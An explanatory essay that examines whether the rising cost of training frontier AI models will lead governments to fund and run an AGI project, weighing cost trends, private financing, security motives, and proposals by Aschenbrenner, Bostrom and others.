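# Will the cost of training force a government AGI project?

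## The argument and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at their level or above. Private companies lead the effort to build it and have so far funded it from profits, investors and lenders. The computation that produces a leading AI model has been getting several times more expensive each year. Some forecasters expect it to cost more than any company can raise, so that a government will have to pay for it and will end up running it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in 2024 that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. Others think profits, borrowing, share sales and revenue from AI itself will cover the cost. A third group also expects the government to take control, but for reasons of national security, regardless of who pays.

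### Training runs and clusters

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, starts out as a huge set of random numbers. Training feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this across trillions of words. The whole computation is called a training run and lasts weeks or months. Its size is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at ten thousand times as many. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's hardware and spending, estimates that the largest known run by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, was about 25 times larger than GPT-4's. There may be larger runs that aren't publicly known, since companies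 now disclose little about their newest models.

Training Grok 4 on a single 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Developers therefore train on a cluster, which consists of many thousands of chips linked so that they can constantly exchange results, together with the buildings, cooling and power supply. A cabinet of 72 chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as one in an ordinary data centre, and needs liquid cooling. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas needs as much electricity as Seattle and $32 billion of construction and equipment. It will have more than 250 times the computing power of the cluster that trained GPT-4. As of November 2026, the largest known AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives its capacity as equivalent to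 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power.

Developers pay for bigger runs because bigger runs have worked. A model's prediction error has fallen quite smoothly as the computation and data used to train it grew, a pattern researchers describe with "scaling laws", and more useful abilities have tended to come with the lower error. But scaling laws don't predict which abilities a particular error will bring, so nobody can tell from them whether the next tenfold increase will produce AGI or a somewhat better assistant. Belfield makes continued scaling a key assumption. He accepts that his case for a joint government and company project would lose much of its force if the laws failed, or if giant clusters became unnecessary because of better algorithms or training distributed across many sites.

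### Who pays now

OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent the computers they use from hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains that Google and Meta mostly own theirs. When a developer rents, the cloud company finances the cluster first, and the developer pays it back over years from revenue and outside investment. Sometimes a developer rents from a competitor. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

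Spending on AI computing has grown quickly. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. According to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The hyperscalers behind them spent a combined $156.1 billion on long-lived assets in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

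### The five steps

People who expect cost to bring in the state rarely write the argument out in full. Written out, it runs:

1. The cost of the largest training run keeps rising.
2. That cost will pass what private parties can pay, or will pay.
3. Someone will still want the run done.
4. Only a state can pay for it.
5. A state that pays will run the project.

The conclusion depends on all five steps. A reader who thinks each step is 80% likely, assuming the earlier steps are true, should think the conclusion is about 33% likely.

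The rise in cost is the best-documented part of the argument. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost about 3.5-fold. Cost has grown more slowly largely because a dollar buys more computing each year. If the trend holds, the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. It is less clear whether the trend will hold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes, gives a lower rate of cost growth, 2.4-fold a year, when measured from 2016. It also suggests that growth in computing may be slowing as power, capital and data replace chip supply as the limits. Chip output, power supply and how long developers are willing to let a run last are therefore as relevant as financial evidence.

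The second step depends on how much companies can pay, which is set by their cash flow and credit, and how much they will pay, which is set by the return they expect. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide AI investment was approaching $1 trillion a year and already taking most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Once they can no longer increase that share, keeping up fourfold growth in their computing power would require total investment to more than double every year, which looks feasible only if AI itself speeds up the economy dramatically. Yet Campbell Hutcheson's August 2026 study of Anthropic's expansion, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The two findings are consistent if financing becomes the constraint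 towards the end of the decade rather than next year. Company accounts, debt markets, AI revenue and how investors behave when spending exceeds income are all relevant to this step.

The third step may be the weakest. A run that nobody can afford this year will be cheaper later. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that prices for a given level of AI performance are dropping faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the example of a 2023 model that took tens of millions of dollars to train and could have been matched three years later for less than $10 million. A company whose budget has stopped growing also still adds chips every year, and the new ones are better. So investors who refuse to pay may only delay the run. The argument therefore requires somebody who is unwilling to wait, most likely a government that fears a rival will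 get there first, and this makes it in good part an argument about security.

The claim that only a state can pay depends on ruling out every other wealthy funder, including coalitions of companies and the suppliers who profit from the building. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *Who Owns the Foundation?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia was in talks to guarantee roughly $250 billion of financing so that OpenAI could lease a 10-gigawatt data centre in Ohio. The talks may not lead to a contract, but such a guarantee would make Nvidia the backstop, covering lenders' losses if the borrower cannot pay, a role people usually expect a government to fill. The claim also assumes that the state has the money and the will. Belfield expects that governments would borrow for such a project, and observes that successive US administrations have refused to borrow trillions for clean energy and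 have instead used limited public funds to draw in private investment. He thinks they are more likely to treat AI like clean energy than like a war. Budgets, borrowing costs and votes in Congress are the evidence for whether the state has the money and the will.

The last step of the argument, from a government paying for the project to running it, depends on what states have done when they paid for large technical projects, and on what "running" means.

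### Run cost, capital cost and capex

Much of the disagreement over whether companies can afford the next run comes from people using one word, "cost", for three different sums.

The run cost is one training run's share of the cluster's cost, plus power and staff. The capital cost is the full price of building the cluster, which someone must finance before anyone uses it. Suppose for simplicity that Stargate Abilene's $32 billion of buildings and equipment lasts four years and that one training run occupies all of it for three months. The run takes up a sixteenth of the cluster's life, so its share of the capital cost is $2 billion. Belfield uses a similar rule of thumb, that a cluster costs around ten times as much as a run on it. In his table of model generations, runs costing $1 billion to $10 billion are matched with clusters costing $10 billion to $100 billion.

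The run cost leaves out most of what a company spends to develop a model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went on experiments, not on final training runs or serving users. The capital cost overstates the price of a model, because after the run the owner can use the cluster to serve customers, train the next model or rent it out. Lenders count on the income from those later uses when they finance clusters. The capital cost is usually the right figure for the second step of the argument, because someone has to raise that sum in advance, but the calculation should also include the income from the rest of the cluster's life.

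Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's yearly spending on all long-lived assets. Amazon's includes warehouses and Google's includes the servers behind its search engine, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out, although AI accounts for a large and growing part of both. Even the AI part covers much more than training frontier models. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) probably had access to less than half the world's AI chips at the end of 2025.

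Confusing these sums can make the argument seem settled when it isn't. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the very largest companies might be able to afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, as a bet on the scale of the company itself, but that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably require a state. Epoch AI now projects that the hyperscalers' capex will exceed $1 trillion in 2027. This doesn't mean that private money has reached Belfield's threshold, because the projection adds up several companies' spending on hundreds of purposes in many places, and he meant a single cluster. The projection does show that capital on that scale exists in private hands, but not whether any one company could commit so much of it to one cluster.

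### Paying and controlling

Edward Parker and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, built a framework of possible futures for AI development around the question of who pays for training (Parker, Miller and Levaunt (2025), in *Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?*). They report that some people think governments could achieve world-changing gains in productivity and well-being, and the advantages of getting there first, by coordinating national and global resources behind very large investments. Others think the private sector may well be able to raise what is needed. Parker and colleagues intend the framework to help judge when each kind of funding is appropriate, which leaves room for public money even where private money is available. The case for government funding, as they report it, does not depend on companies running out of money. If the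 second step failed, there would still be an argument that the state should pay, but no longer a prediction that it must.

Control is a separate matter. A state can fund AI development without directing it, and can direct it without funding it.

| | State does not control | State controls |
|---|---|---|
| State does not fund | xAI trains Grok 4 with private money | The US government issues an export-control directive on advanced AI on 12 June 2026 |
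| State funds | The US government subsidises the chipmaker TSMC under the CHIPS Act | State-funded AI Singapore develops SEA-LION, a family of language models |

The subsidies to TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, pay for factories on American soil but give Washington no say over what anyone trains on the chips. Funcas' *The AI Gold Rush* (2026) cites the directive of 12 June as a sign of how far security concerns now reach into the industry. That directive restricted private companies' models, but the government bought nothing. SEA-LION, which covers eleven Southeast Asian languages, comes closest to a project that a state both funds and runs, but it is tiny. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Singapore set aside $52 million for it. Anthropic spent about that much on computing every twelve hours in the third quarter of 2026.

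Government control can range from an export rule to a Manhattan Project, so the fifth step needs a definite threshold. Anderson-Samways and Delaney drew one up for a forecasting workshop and present it in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*. An effort counts as a government project if the state decides whether and when training starts and stops, and also acquires the finished model so that it can decide how to use it. Officials need not choose the data or supervise the engineers. A contractor may keep a copy of the model, provided the government can deploy its own copy as it sees fit.

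Two of the paper's hypothetical cases fall just short of being a government AGI project. In one, the White House receives daily reports on a company's training run and can halt it, but never does. The government acquires nothing, because the company keeps the model and releases it as it likes. In the other, the law obliges a company to hand over a copy of any model with certain military uses, but the government has no part in the training. An arrangement that combined both powers could qualify.

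Neither test depends on funding. A government could lend a company the full price of a cluster and leave it free to train and sell what it liked, and that would not be a government project. It could also use the law to take both powers over a training run that private investors had fully funded.

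## The case that costs will bring in the state

### Early warnings about cost

By 2018, people were already trying to work out when AI training would become unaffordable. OpenAI estimated that year that the computation used in the largest AI experiments had been doubling every three and a half months since 2012, or growing more than tenfold a year. Chips were getting cheaper much more slowly, so most of the growth had to come from bigger budgets. Ryan Carey (2018) tried to calculate how long budgets could keep up in *Interpreting AI compute trends*.

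He began with AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that cost DeepMind roughly $10 million, and estimated that the cost of a record-sized experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government, he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, based on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Going from $10 million to $20 billion takes 3.3 tenfold increases, so companies would reach their limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The government could afford one more tenfold increase, so it would reach its limit in five or six years.

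So a funder with ten times the money of the largest companies would have kept the trend going for little more than a year. At the slower growth in cost Epoch AI has measured since 2020, about 3.5-fold a year, the same advantage would last a bit under two years. Carey concluded that the trend had to end, but he did not predict that the government would take over when the companies stopped. *On AI and Compute*, an essay that discussed his figures, presented them as a limit on companies, even ones the size of Google and Amazon.

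In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology repeated the exercise, comparing the rising cost with public projects instead of company budgets. At Google's cloud prices, the trend implied that training a model would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. A single training run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, by October 2022, and as much as the $13.25 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023. By June 2026 it would cost more than annual US GDP. If the computing a dollar bought doubled every two years, that would be delayed only until May 2027. Chips would run out even sooner, since by the end of 2025 one model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years.

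They described a $2 billion training run as "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state", which sounds like an early version of the cost argument, but they did not propose that a state pay for one. They expected the trend to break within two or three years, thought it might have broken already, and advised policymakers to invest in skilled researchers rather than try to outspend rivals on computing. The comparison with a nation-state is also out of date, since OpenAI, at its 2026 rate, spends $2 billion on computing about every two weeks.

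The two analyses disagree about how much the government has spent on past projects. Lohn and Musser put the cost of the Apollo programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, equivalent to about $450 billion. Carey puts the whole of NASA at about 0.55% in its peak year, which would be about $110 billion. His 1% for the Manhattan Project is too high as a yearly rate, because the source he quotes compares three years of spending with one year's GDP. A ceiling on state spending based on such precedents can therefore vary about fourfold depending on the source.

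The trend did break, and even Grok 4 is only about the size that Lohn and Musser's trendline would have reached in the second half of 2022. Growth slowed while training runs still cost far less than $20 billion, so the companies cannot have hit the ceiling that Carey assumed for them. Both analyses support the idea that fast-growing costs eventually reach somebody's spending limit, and both predicted slower growth as a result, but neither gives a reason to think that the state would pay to prevent the slowdown.

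By 2024 the business press had taken up the worry. In *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, Meyer (2024) wrote that the cost of training, relative to the capabilities gained, would at some point become "too much for any company to bear", so what a company can bear depends on what the model is worth. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, made a similar point to Meyer about whole economies, saying that the capabilities would have to be "quite good" to justify spending 1% of GDP.

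A week later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, did name governments as a source of money, in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times (April 2024). He had just said that models then in training cost close to $1 billion, and that those of 2025 and 2026 would cost nearer $5 billion or $10 billion. Klein suggested that soon only giant corporations and companies attached to them could afford to continue, and mentioned governments as a possibility. Amodei agreed, saying that a developer could be a large company or partner with one, "Or governments would be the other source."

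In his answer, Amodei was accepting a list that Klein had drawn up, with governments last, rather than forecasting state funding. His point was that a small independent developer could not pay for such models alone, which is at least as good a reason to expect an alliance with Amazon or Microsoft as to expect state funding. When Klein later asked whether the government should build its own models, Amodei thought some governments would, but pointed out that a government trying to spend $100 billion on a model would have to hire staff under government rules. He was more confident that governments should use and adapt existing models.

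### Aschenbrenner on cost

Leopold Aschenbrenner does not expect private money to run out, although two sentences in his *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, seem to state the cost argument outright. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he writes of the giant cluster he expects by about 2030, "Perhaps it will take a national consortium." In *IV. The Project*, he predicts that "Congress will appropriate trillions for chips and power".

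The sentence about a consortium ends a passage about electricity. The cluster would need 100 gigawatts, which is more than a fifth of US production and would take hundreds of power plants. Just before this, Aschenbrenner says that willingness to spend did not seem to be "the binding constraint at the moment", at least for training clusters. People in the industry were asking where they could find ten gigawatts. In this essay, he mostly wants the government to loosen restrictions, through faster permits, exemptions from environmental review, and freedom for companies to burn natural gas. He estimates that gas plants for the whole 100 gigawatts would cost about $100 billion, a tenth of the price of the cluster.

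He is optimistic about revenue. Microsoft Office had around 350 million paying subscribers, and he suggests that a third of them might pay $100 a month for an AI add-on, or $140 billion a year in total. He expects technology companies with AI revenue on that scale to invest hundreds of billions of dollars each and to sell bonds in similar amounts. He thinks an AI that could do even a fraction of the world's white-collar work would pay for the trillion-dollar cluster. He mentions the state only after this, writing that, "if nothing else", the importance of AI for national security could motivate a government project. This is the closest he comes to saying that a government would pay where investors would not, and the motive he gives is still security. He also thinks AGI will probably need a cluster costing $100 billion or less, so by his own forecast the trillion-dollar cluster probably isn't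 needed to reach it.

*The Project* gives espionage, the chain of command, safety and international instability as reasons to expect the state to take charge. It never says that companies will be unable to pay. The money matters mainly because spending trillions of public dollars would involve Congress.

Dwarkesh Patel's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview from when the essays came out, shows even more clearly that Aschenbrenner expects the state to step in for security reasons. When Patel said that a 100-gigawatt data centre "is like a state project", Aschenbrenner answered with private plans, including a reported $100 billion cluster for OpenAI and Microsoft, and with forecasts of AI revenue. Patel later asked whether he would still want a national project if China were not close behind. Aschenbrenner replied that Russia and other states would still make tight security necessary.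 But he conceded that if AGI had arrived in 2005, when American power had no serious challenger, there would have been more room for less government involvement. His view of the government's role changes in this example even though he changes only the rivalry and not the cost of the cluster.

### Why a state might pay when investors would not

A better version of the cost argument is that a training run could be worth its price to a country but not to any investor, even if companies could afford it. Suppose a $500 billion cluster has an even chance of producing a model worth $2 trillion to the country, and the developer would collect a fifth of this value. The country can expect a benefit of $1 trillion, twice the cost. The developer can expect only $200 billion, so it should refuse. As runs get more expensive, more of them will be worth the price to a country but not to an investor.

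One cause of the gap is that developers must commit capital before they know their revenue. Amodei explained the danger to Patel in early 2026. Building a data centre takes a year or two, so Anthropic had to decide then how much computing it would want in 2027. Its annualised revenue was about $10 billion and had been growing tenfold a year. If that continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and the company could order computing to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years. But if it did and revenue came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He thought that AI matching "a country of geniuses" was probably one to three years away, but he was planning for hundreds of billions rather than trillions because the revenue might come a year or more later than the technology.

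Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) explains why private firms tend to invest too little in risky research. They can't fully insure against failure, because a fully insured researcher would have little reason to succeed. The best private solution, Arrow argued, is a large corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, so that the successes pay for the failures. A training cluster that costs several years' revenue is too large to fit this model. Arrow thought governments were better able to bear the risks of research, and gave the example of military "cost-plus" contracts, under which the state pays whatever the work costs and adds a fee.

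If the danger is that revenue will arrive late, the natural remedy is a guarantee, and a full government project would be excessive. A government can promise to buy unsold computing or to cover part of the lenders' losses, and leave the training to the company. Covering only part of the losses keeps some of the company's own money at risk.

Even a guarantee may be unnecessary if everyone can wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors who are unsure of their returns will build in stages, checking what one cluster earns before they pay for the next. Each tenfold increase in scale also adds about a year between starting a project and selling the product. Together these delays would move a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. Uncertainty about revenue is therefore a reason for public money only if a government badly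 wants the cluster about five years sooner.

A second cause of the gap is copying. Arrow observed that knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce. Companies reveal some of what they know through their products, employees take more with them when they change jobs, and patents protect only part of the rest. All of this applies to AI. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic could not entirely prevent competitors from using its models in their own work. A developer that pays for the first training run at a new scale also pays for lessons that will make its rivals' runs cheaper.

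Copying makes the reward for research too small even when the research succeeds. A subsidy solves this problem, whether it comes as grants, tax relief or cheap computing, but a guarantee against failure doesn't. Copying is a weaker argument for a government project, particularly a secret one. It benefits the public because other people can use the result, and Arrow's ideal was to distribute knowledge free of charge. A classified project would lose much of the benefit that justified spending public money on it.

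Copying is also a weaker reason than it seems, because rivals can copy what a company learns but not its machines. The cluster is the largest cost, and its owner can still rent it out no matter who makes the next discovery. Competition may push spending too high if several companies build for a market that only one or two of them can win. Amodei told Patel that he suspected some competitors had not "written down the spreadsheet" and didn't understand the risks they were taking.

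A state can also value things that earn investors nothing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposes that the US government pay for training runs "with no obvious commercial value" to learn what models can do years before they become economical to build. Klein had a similar idea when he asked Amodei whether regulators could understand the technology without building it. The economist Charles Jones estimates one public benefit in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). US policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If that risk is spread over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. For the United States that is well over $1 trillion a year. Investors could not recover that money by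 charging the people it protected.

The kind of help a government gives depends on the benefit it wants. If it wants medical discoveries and higher productivity, it can subsidise companies and let them sell the results. Jones's estimate supports spending on safety, and a government that took it seriously might prefer the next large training run to happen later. A government that wants early warning of dangerous abilities has a better reason to commission a run itself. It would then choose when to train the model and would keep it afterwards, which satisfies both conditions that Anderson-Samways and Delaney set for a government project, though the run might fall well short of AGI. Similarly, a government that wants a military advantage will not want the developer to sell the same model to everyone.

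The cost argument is most convincing when combined with concerns about security. Private investors will pay for a training run while it is commercially attractive. As the price rises, companies may drop out because the commercial case fails, while a government that fears a rival still thinks the run is worth buying. The government is then the only customer left.

The last reason is that states usually borrow more cheaply than companies. During the Second World War the United States borrowed over 60% of its GDP, which Aschenbrenner equates to more than $17 trillion today. Lower interest rates save relatively little on AI clusters, though, because clusters don't last long. If a $1 trillion cluster is bought entirely with a loan and lasts four years, repaying the loan in equal instalments over that time takes about $309 billion a year at 9% interest and $279 billion at 4.5%. Halving the rate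 cuts the payments by only about 10%, because most of each payment goes towards the principal. On a fifty-year loan for a dam, the same change in rates would cut them by about 45%.

Cheap borrowing doesn't require a government project either, since a state can lend to a company directly or guarantee its debt so that private lenders charge less. Lenders accept a low rate from the state because taxpayers will repay them even if the cluster earns nothing, so part of the apparent saving is risk that has moved to taxpayers.

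Most of these reasons lead to a subsidy or a guarantee. Arrow's account of insurance suggests how a state that offered either might become more involved. An insurer has trouble telling bad luck from bad decisions. A government that covers a tenth of a developer's losses can probably leave the developer alone. One that pays for an entire cluster on a cost-plus contract carries nearly all the risk, and it must either supervise the spending or accept waste, which Arrow thought such contracts were notorious for encouraging. Supervision might start with audits and grow into a veto over new clusters, which is close to deciding when training starts. But a government would need some reason beyond protecting its money to demand a copy of the finished model.

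## The case that private money will be enough

Private money can be enough even if a company's profits don't cover its next cluster. The company can build a cluster with investors' money, train a model on it and sell access to the model. If sales grow, investors conclude that a larger cluster would also be profitable, and they fund it before the company has the revenue to cover it.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), describes in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* a cycle in which more computing leads to better models, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments fund more computing. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same years, its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion.

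OpenAI's computing capacity and revenue both grew about threefold a year, but the revenue didn't necessarily cover the cost of the computing. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that price, 1.9 gigawatts would cost $19 billion to $28 billion a year. That is about as much as OpenAI was earning, or more, and OpenAI also had to pay its staff, so outside money has to make up the difference.

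### Profitable models, unprofitable companies

Amodei explained such losses to Patel by saying that "each model makes money, but the company loses money." In his simplified example, a model that cost $1 billion to train last year brings in $4 billion this year and costs $1 billion to run for customers, so it makes a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money this year because it is spending $10 billion to train the next model.

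In this example, every dollar spent on training brings back three dollars a year later, after the cost of serving customers. A company that tripled its training budget every year could therefore pay for it entirely from sales. A company that multiplied its budget by ten every year would need outside money for 70% of it: $7 billion in the first year, $70 billion in the second and $700 billion in the third. The amount needed from investors would keep growing tenfold a year as the business matured, until they could not provide more or the company settled for slower growth.

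A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*, argues that AI companies' losses come from growth and would end if growth stopped. A company with a gross margin of 50% keeps half its revenue after paying the direct cost of serving customers. It can therefore use half its computers for customers and earn enough to pay for the other half, which it uses for research. But suppose it will have three times as many computers next year. Half of those will serve customers, and that half is one and a half times its total today. It couldn't put that much computing into research this year even if it stopped serving customers.

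The industry's computing has been growing about threefold a year. Amodei expects this growth to level off too, and he doubts that even an economy transformed by AI would grow by more than 10% to 20% a year. His account suggests that the companies could survive a slowdown. It gives weaker support to the idea that private money can pay for several more tenfold increases, because the companies in his account become profitable by no longer attempting them.

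Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* tests the claim that each model pays for itself, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and the products sold with it. OpenAI probably earned a decent gross margin from running them, but after counting research and development, Epoch AI found that they lost money over their lifetime because GPT-5 did not stay ahead for long enough. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. This is only one generation of models, and some of the research presumably helped OpenAI build the next. Still, Amodei's $2 billion profit depends on a model selling well for about a year, and GPT-5 led for much less time than that.

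### Aschenbrenner's tenfold steps

Aschenbrenner makes the same argument in *Situational Awareness* with much larger numbers. He estimated that the cluster used for GPT-4 cost about $500 million, which Microsoft and OpenAI could have repaid from their reported billions in yearly AI revenue. He thought a 2024 cluster costing billions would also pay off if their revenue stayed on course for $10 billion a year. He calls the boom "investment-led" because companies order chips long before they can sell what the chips make possible. As long as the last order pays off, he expects investors to bet on an order ten times larger.

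Spending has grown faster than he forecast. He expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, but by May of that year Epoch AI's estimate was approaching $1 trillion. However, his evidence that tenfold steps pay for themselves was one cluster that had cost $500 million and a forecast about the next. A trillion-dollar cluster would cost 2,000 times as much as that $500 million cluster. Private investors have funded railways and telecoms networks on a comparable scale, but that only shows they can spend that much.

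For the later steps, Aschenbrenner relies on AI taking over part of the world's white-collar work, for which employers pay tens of trillions of dollars a year. He notes in a footnote that this revenue may be delayed, because companies may have to reorganise their work to get much out of early AI models. Revenue might then jump with later models, which should be easier to adopt if they can start work much as a new colleague does. But if most of the money arrives with the last and most capable model, his mechanism has a problem, because investors have to fund the earlier steps without seeing each one pay off.

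### How much a cluster has to earn

Suppose a company borrows $100 billion to build a cluster and repays the loan in equal yearly instalments over four years, at 10% interest. Each instalment is:

$100 billion × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10⁻⁴) ≈ $31.5 billion

If half of the company's revenue goes to electricity, staff, sales and other costs, and the other half pays for hardware, it needs annual revenue of about $63 billion. To pay for a $1 trillion cluster on the same terms, it would need about $630 billion.

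The result depends heavily on how long the cluster stays useful. The table shows the yearly revenue needed for the $100 billion cluster if the loan must be repaid within the cluster's useful life.

| Useful life | 5% interest | 10% interest | 15% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $108 billion | $115 billion | $123 billion |
| 4 years | $56 billion | $63 billion | $70 billion |
| 6 years | $39 billion | $46 billion | $53 billion |

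Raising the interest rate on a four-year loan from 5% to 15% increases the revenue needed by about a quarter. Cutting the loan's life from four years to two at 10% interest increases it by more than 80%.

Treating the whole cluster as if it wore out in four years overstates the revenue it needs, because buildings and power equipment outlast chips. By Aschenbrenner's figures, chips and networking are about 60% of the cost. If the other $40 billion buys things that last twenty years, and lenders accept repayment over that period, the yearly instalments fall to $23.6 billion and the revenue needed to about $47 billion. The owner can also refit the same building with new chips for $60 billion instead of building a new cluster. Lenders who agree to twenty-year loans are betting that somebody will still want the building sixteen years after the first chips are obsolete.

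However, Amodei expects companies to use very roughly half their computing for training and research, because they need customers to raise money and research to keep those customers. The half of the cluster that serves customers then has to bring in the whole $63 billion.

Even a $630 billion cluster looks manageable compared with white-collar wages. If those wages total $20 trillion a year, the low end of Aschenbrenner's range, the cluster would cost about 3% of one year's wages. But employers will pay the full wage for an AI worker only if they can't get one for less. If competition pushes the price down to a tenth of the wage, AI would have to do work that now earns $6.3 trillion in wages, nearly a third of the total, to repay the cost of one cluster.

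### Beyond one company's balance sheet

A developer that could never borrow $1 trillion might still train a model on a $1 trillion cluster by renting it. On the terms above, three months of instalments on a $100 billion cluster come to about $8 billion. If other tenants rented the cluster the rest of the time, a developer could in principle rent it for those three months by paying that amount plus running costs and the owner's profit.

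Aschenbrenner thinks this is unrealistic for the largest clusters. He argues that nobody will build one for a customer who wants it for three months, and that a developer needs computers for experiments and failed runs as well as the final run. Developers would therefore probably have to rent for years. Several could still split the cost, but each would have only part of the cluster at any one time, and a developer whose run needed all of it would have to wait its turn.

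OpenAI already relies on partners' balance sheets. Friar describes a policy of "partnering rather than owning", under which the company commits capital in stages as demand appears. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), she adds that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects go ahead. Partnering allows many companies and lenders to share debts that would be too large for one of them. However, it doesn't create new customers, and the partners also need AI revenue to repay what they borrowed.

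Money can come from abroad too, including governments. A sovereign wealth fund, which invests a state's savings, can buy shares in an AI company for the same reason a pension fund does. The state behind it neither decides when training starts nor receives a copy of the model, so the investment passes neither of Anderson-Samways and Delaney's tests for a government project.

### Bostrom's open global investment

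*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the fullest defence of wide private ownership. In his model, one or more companies develop AGI under rules set by the government of their home country, and people, funds and states worldwide can buy shares.

To separate profits from control, Bostrom imagines three classes of shares that all pay out profits but carry one, ten or a thousand votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and allocate the thousand-vote shares to founders and other key parties. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. The home government could still regulate the company and even halt development, but would promise not to nationalise it.

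His main reasons are political. Investors everywhere would have a stake in protecting the company's property rights, and rival states could share in the profits instead of only racing to build their own AGI. He also thinks the arrangement could happen soon because it is close to what already exists.

He discusses the cost only briefly, in appendices. He writes that the number of private investors with enough money "will start to dwindle" as AI companies come to need hundreds of billions of dollars or more, although this had not yet proved a decisive limitation. Companies usually solve this by selling shares to the public, which gives them more and cheaper capital. In return, they have to disclose information that competitors could use, and their founders may lose control. He says that, compared with a Manhattan Project for AGI, his model "obviates the need for massive government funding".

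Bostrom gives good reasons to think that open ownership would enlarge the pool of money. The United States produces only about 26% of world GDP, so there is a lot of wealth elsewhere. But he assumes that the pool would be large enough, without estimating what a cluster would cost, how much revenue would repay it or how much the world's investors could supply. His model also allows for public money, since governments may offer subsidies and tax breaks or buy shares themselves.

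Bostrom's concern about nationalisation matters more for the financing than he makes clear. If investors want an expected return of 10% but see a 10% chance each year that the government will seize the cluster without compensation, they have to charge about 22%. That raises the instalments on the $100 billion cluster from $31.5 billion to about $40 billion, and the revenue needed from $63 billion to about $81 billion. The expectation that the government will take over AI companies therefore makes it harder for them to raise enough money without its help. Bostrom would reduce the risk of seizure with laws, treaties and data centres spread across several countries. He even suggests remote switches that would let a group of foreign states together shut down American data centres after a seizure, though it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to them.

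### How it could fail

Private money will be enough only if revenue keeps growing, developers can charge well above their costs, and chips stay useful long enough to earn back their price. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by Geoffrey Gertz and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security, describes how each of these could go wrong. They drew on dozens of interviews with people in industry and government. They don't try to settle how the market will develop, but they think the most likely outcome is perhaps between monopoly and wide-open competition, where high costs keep most newcomers out but no single company dominates.

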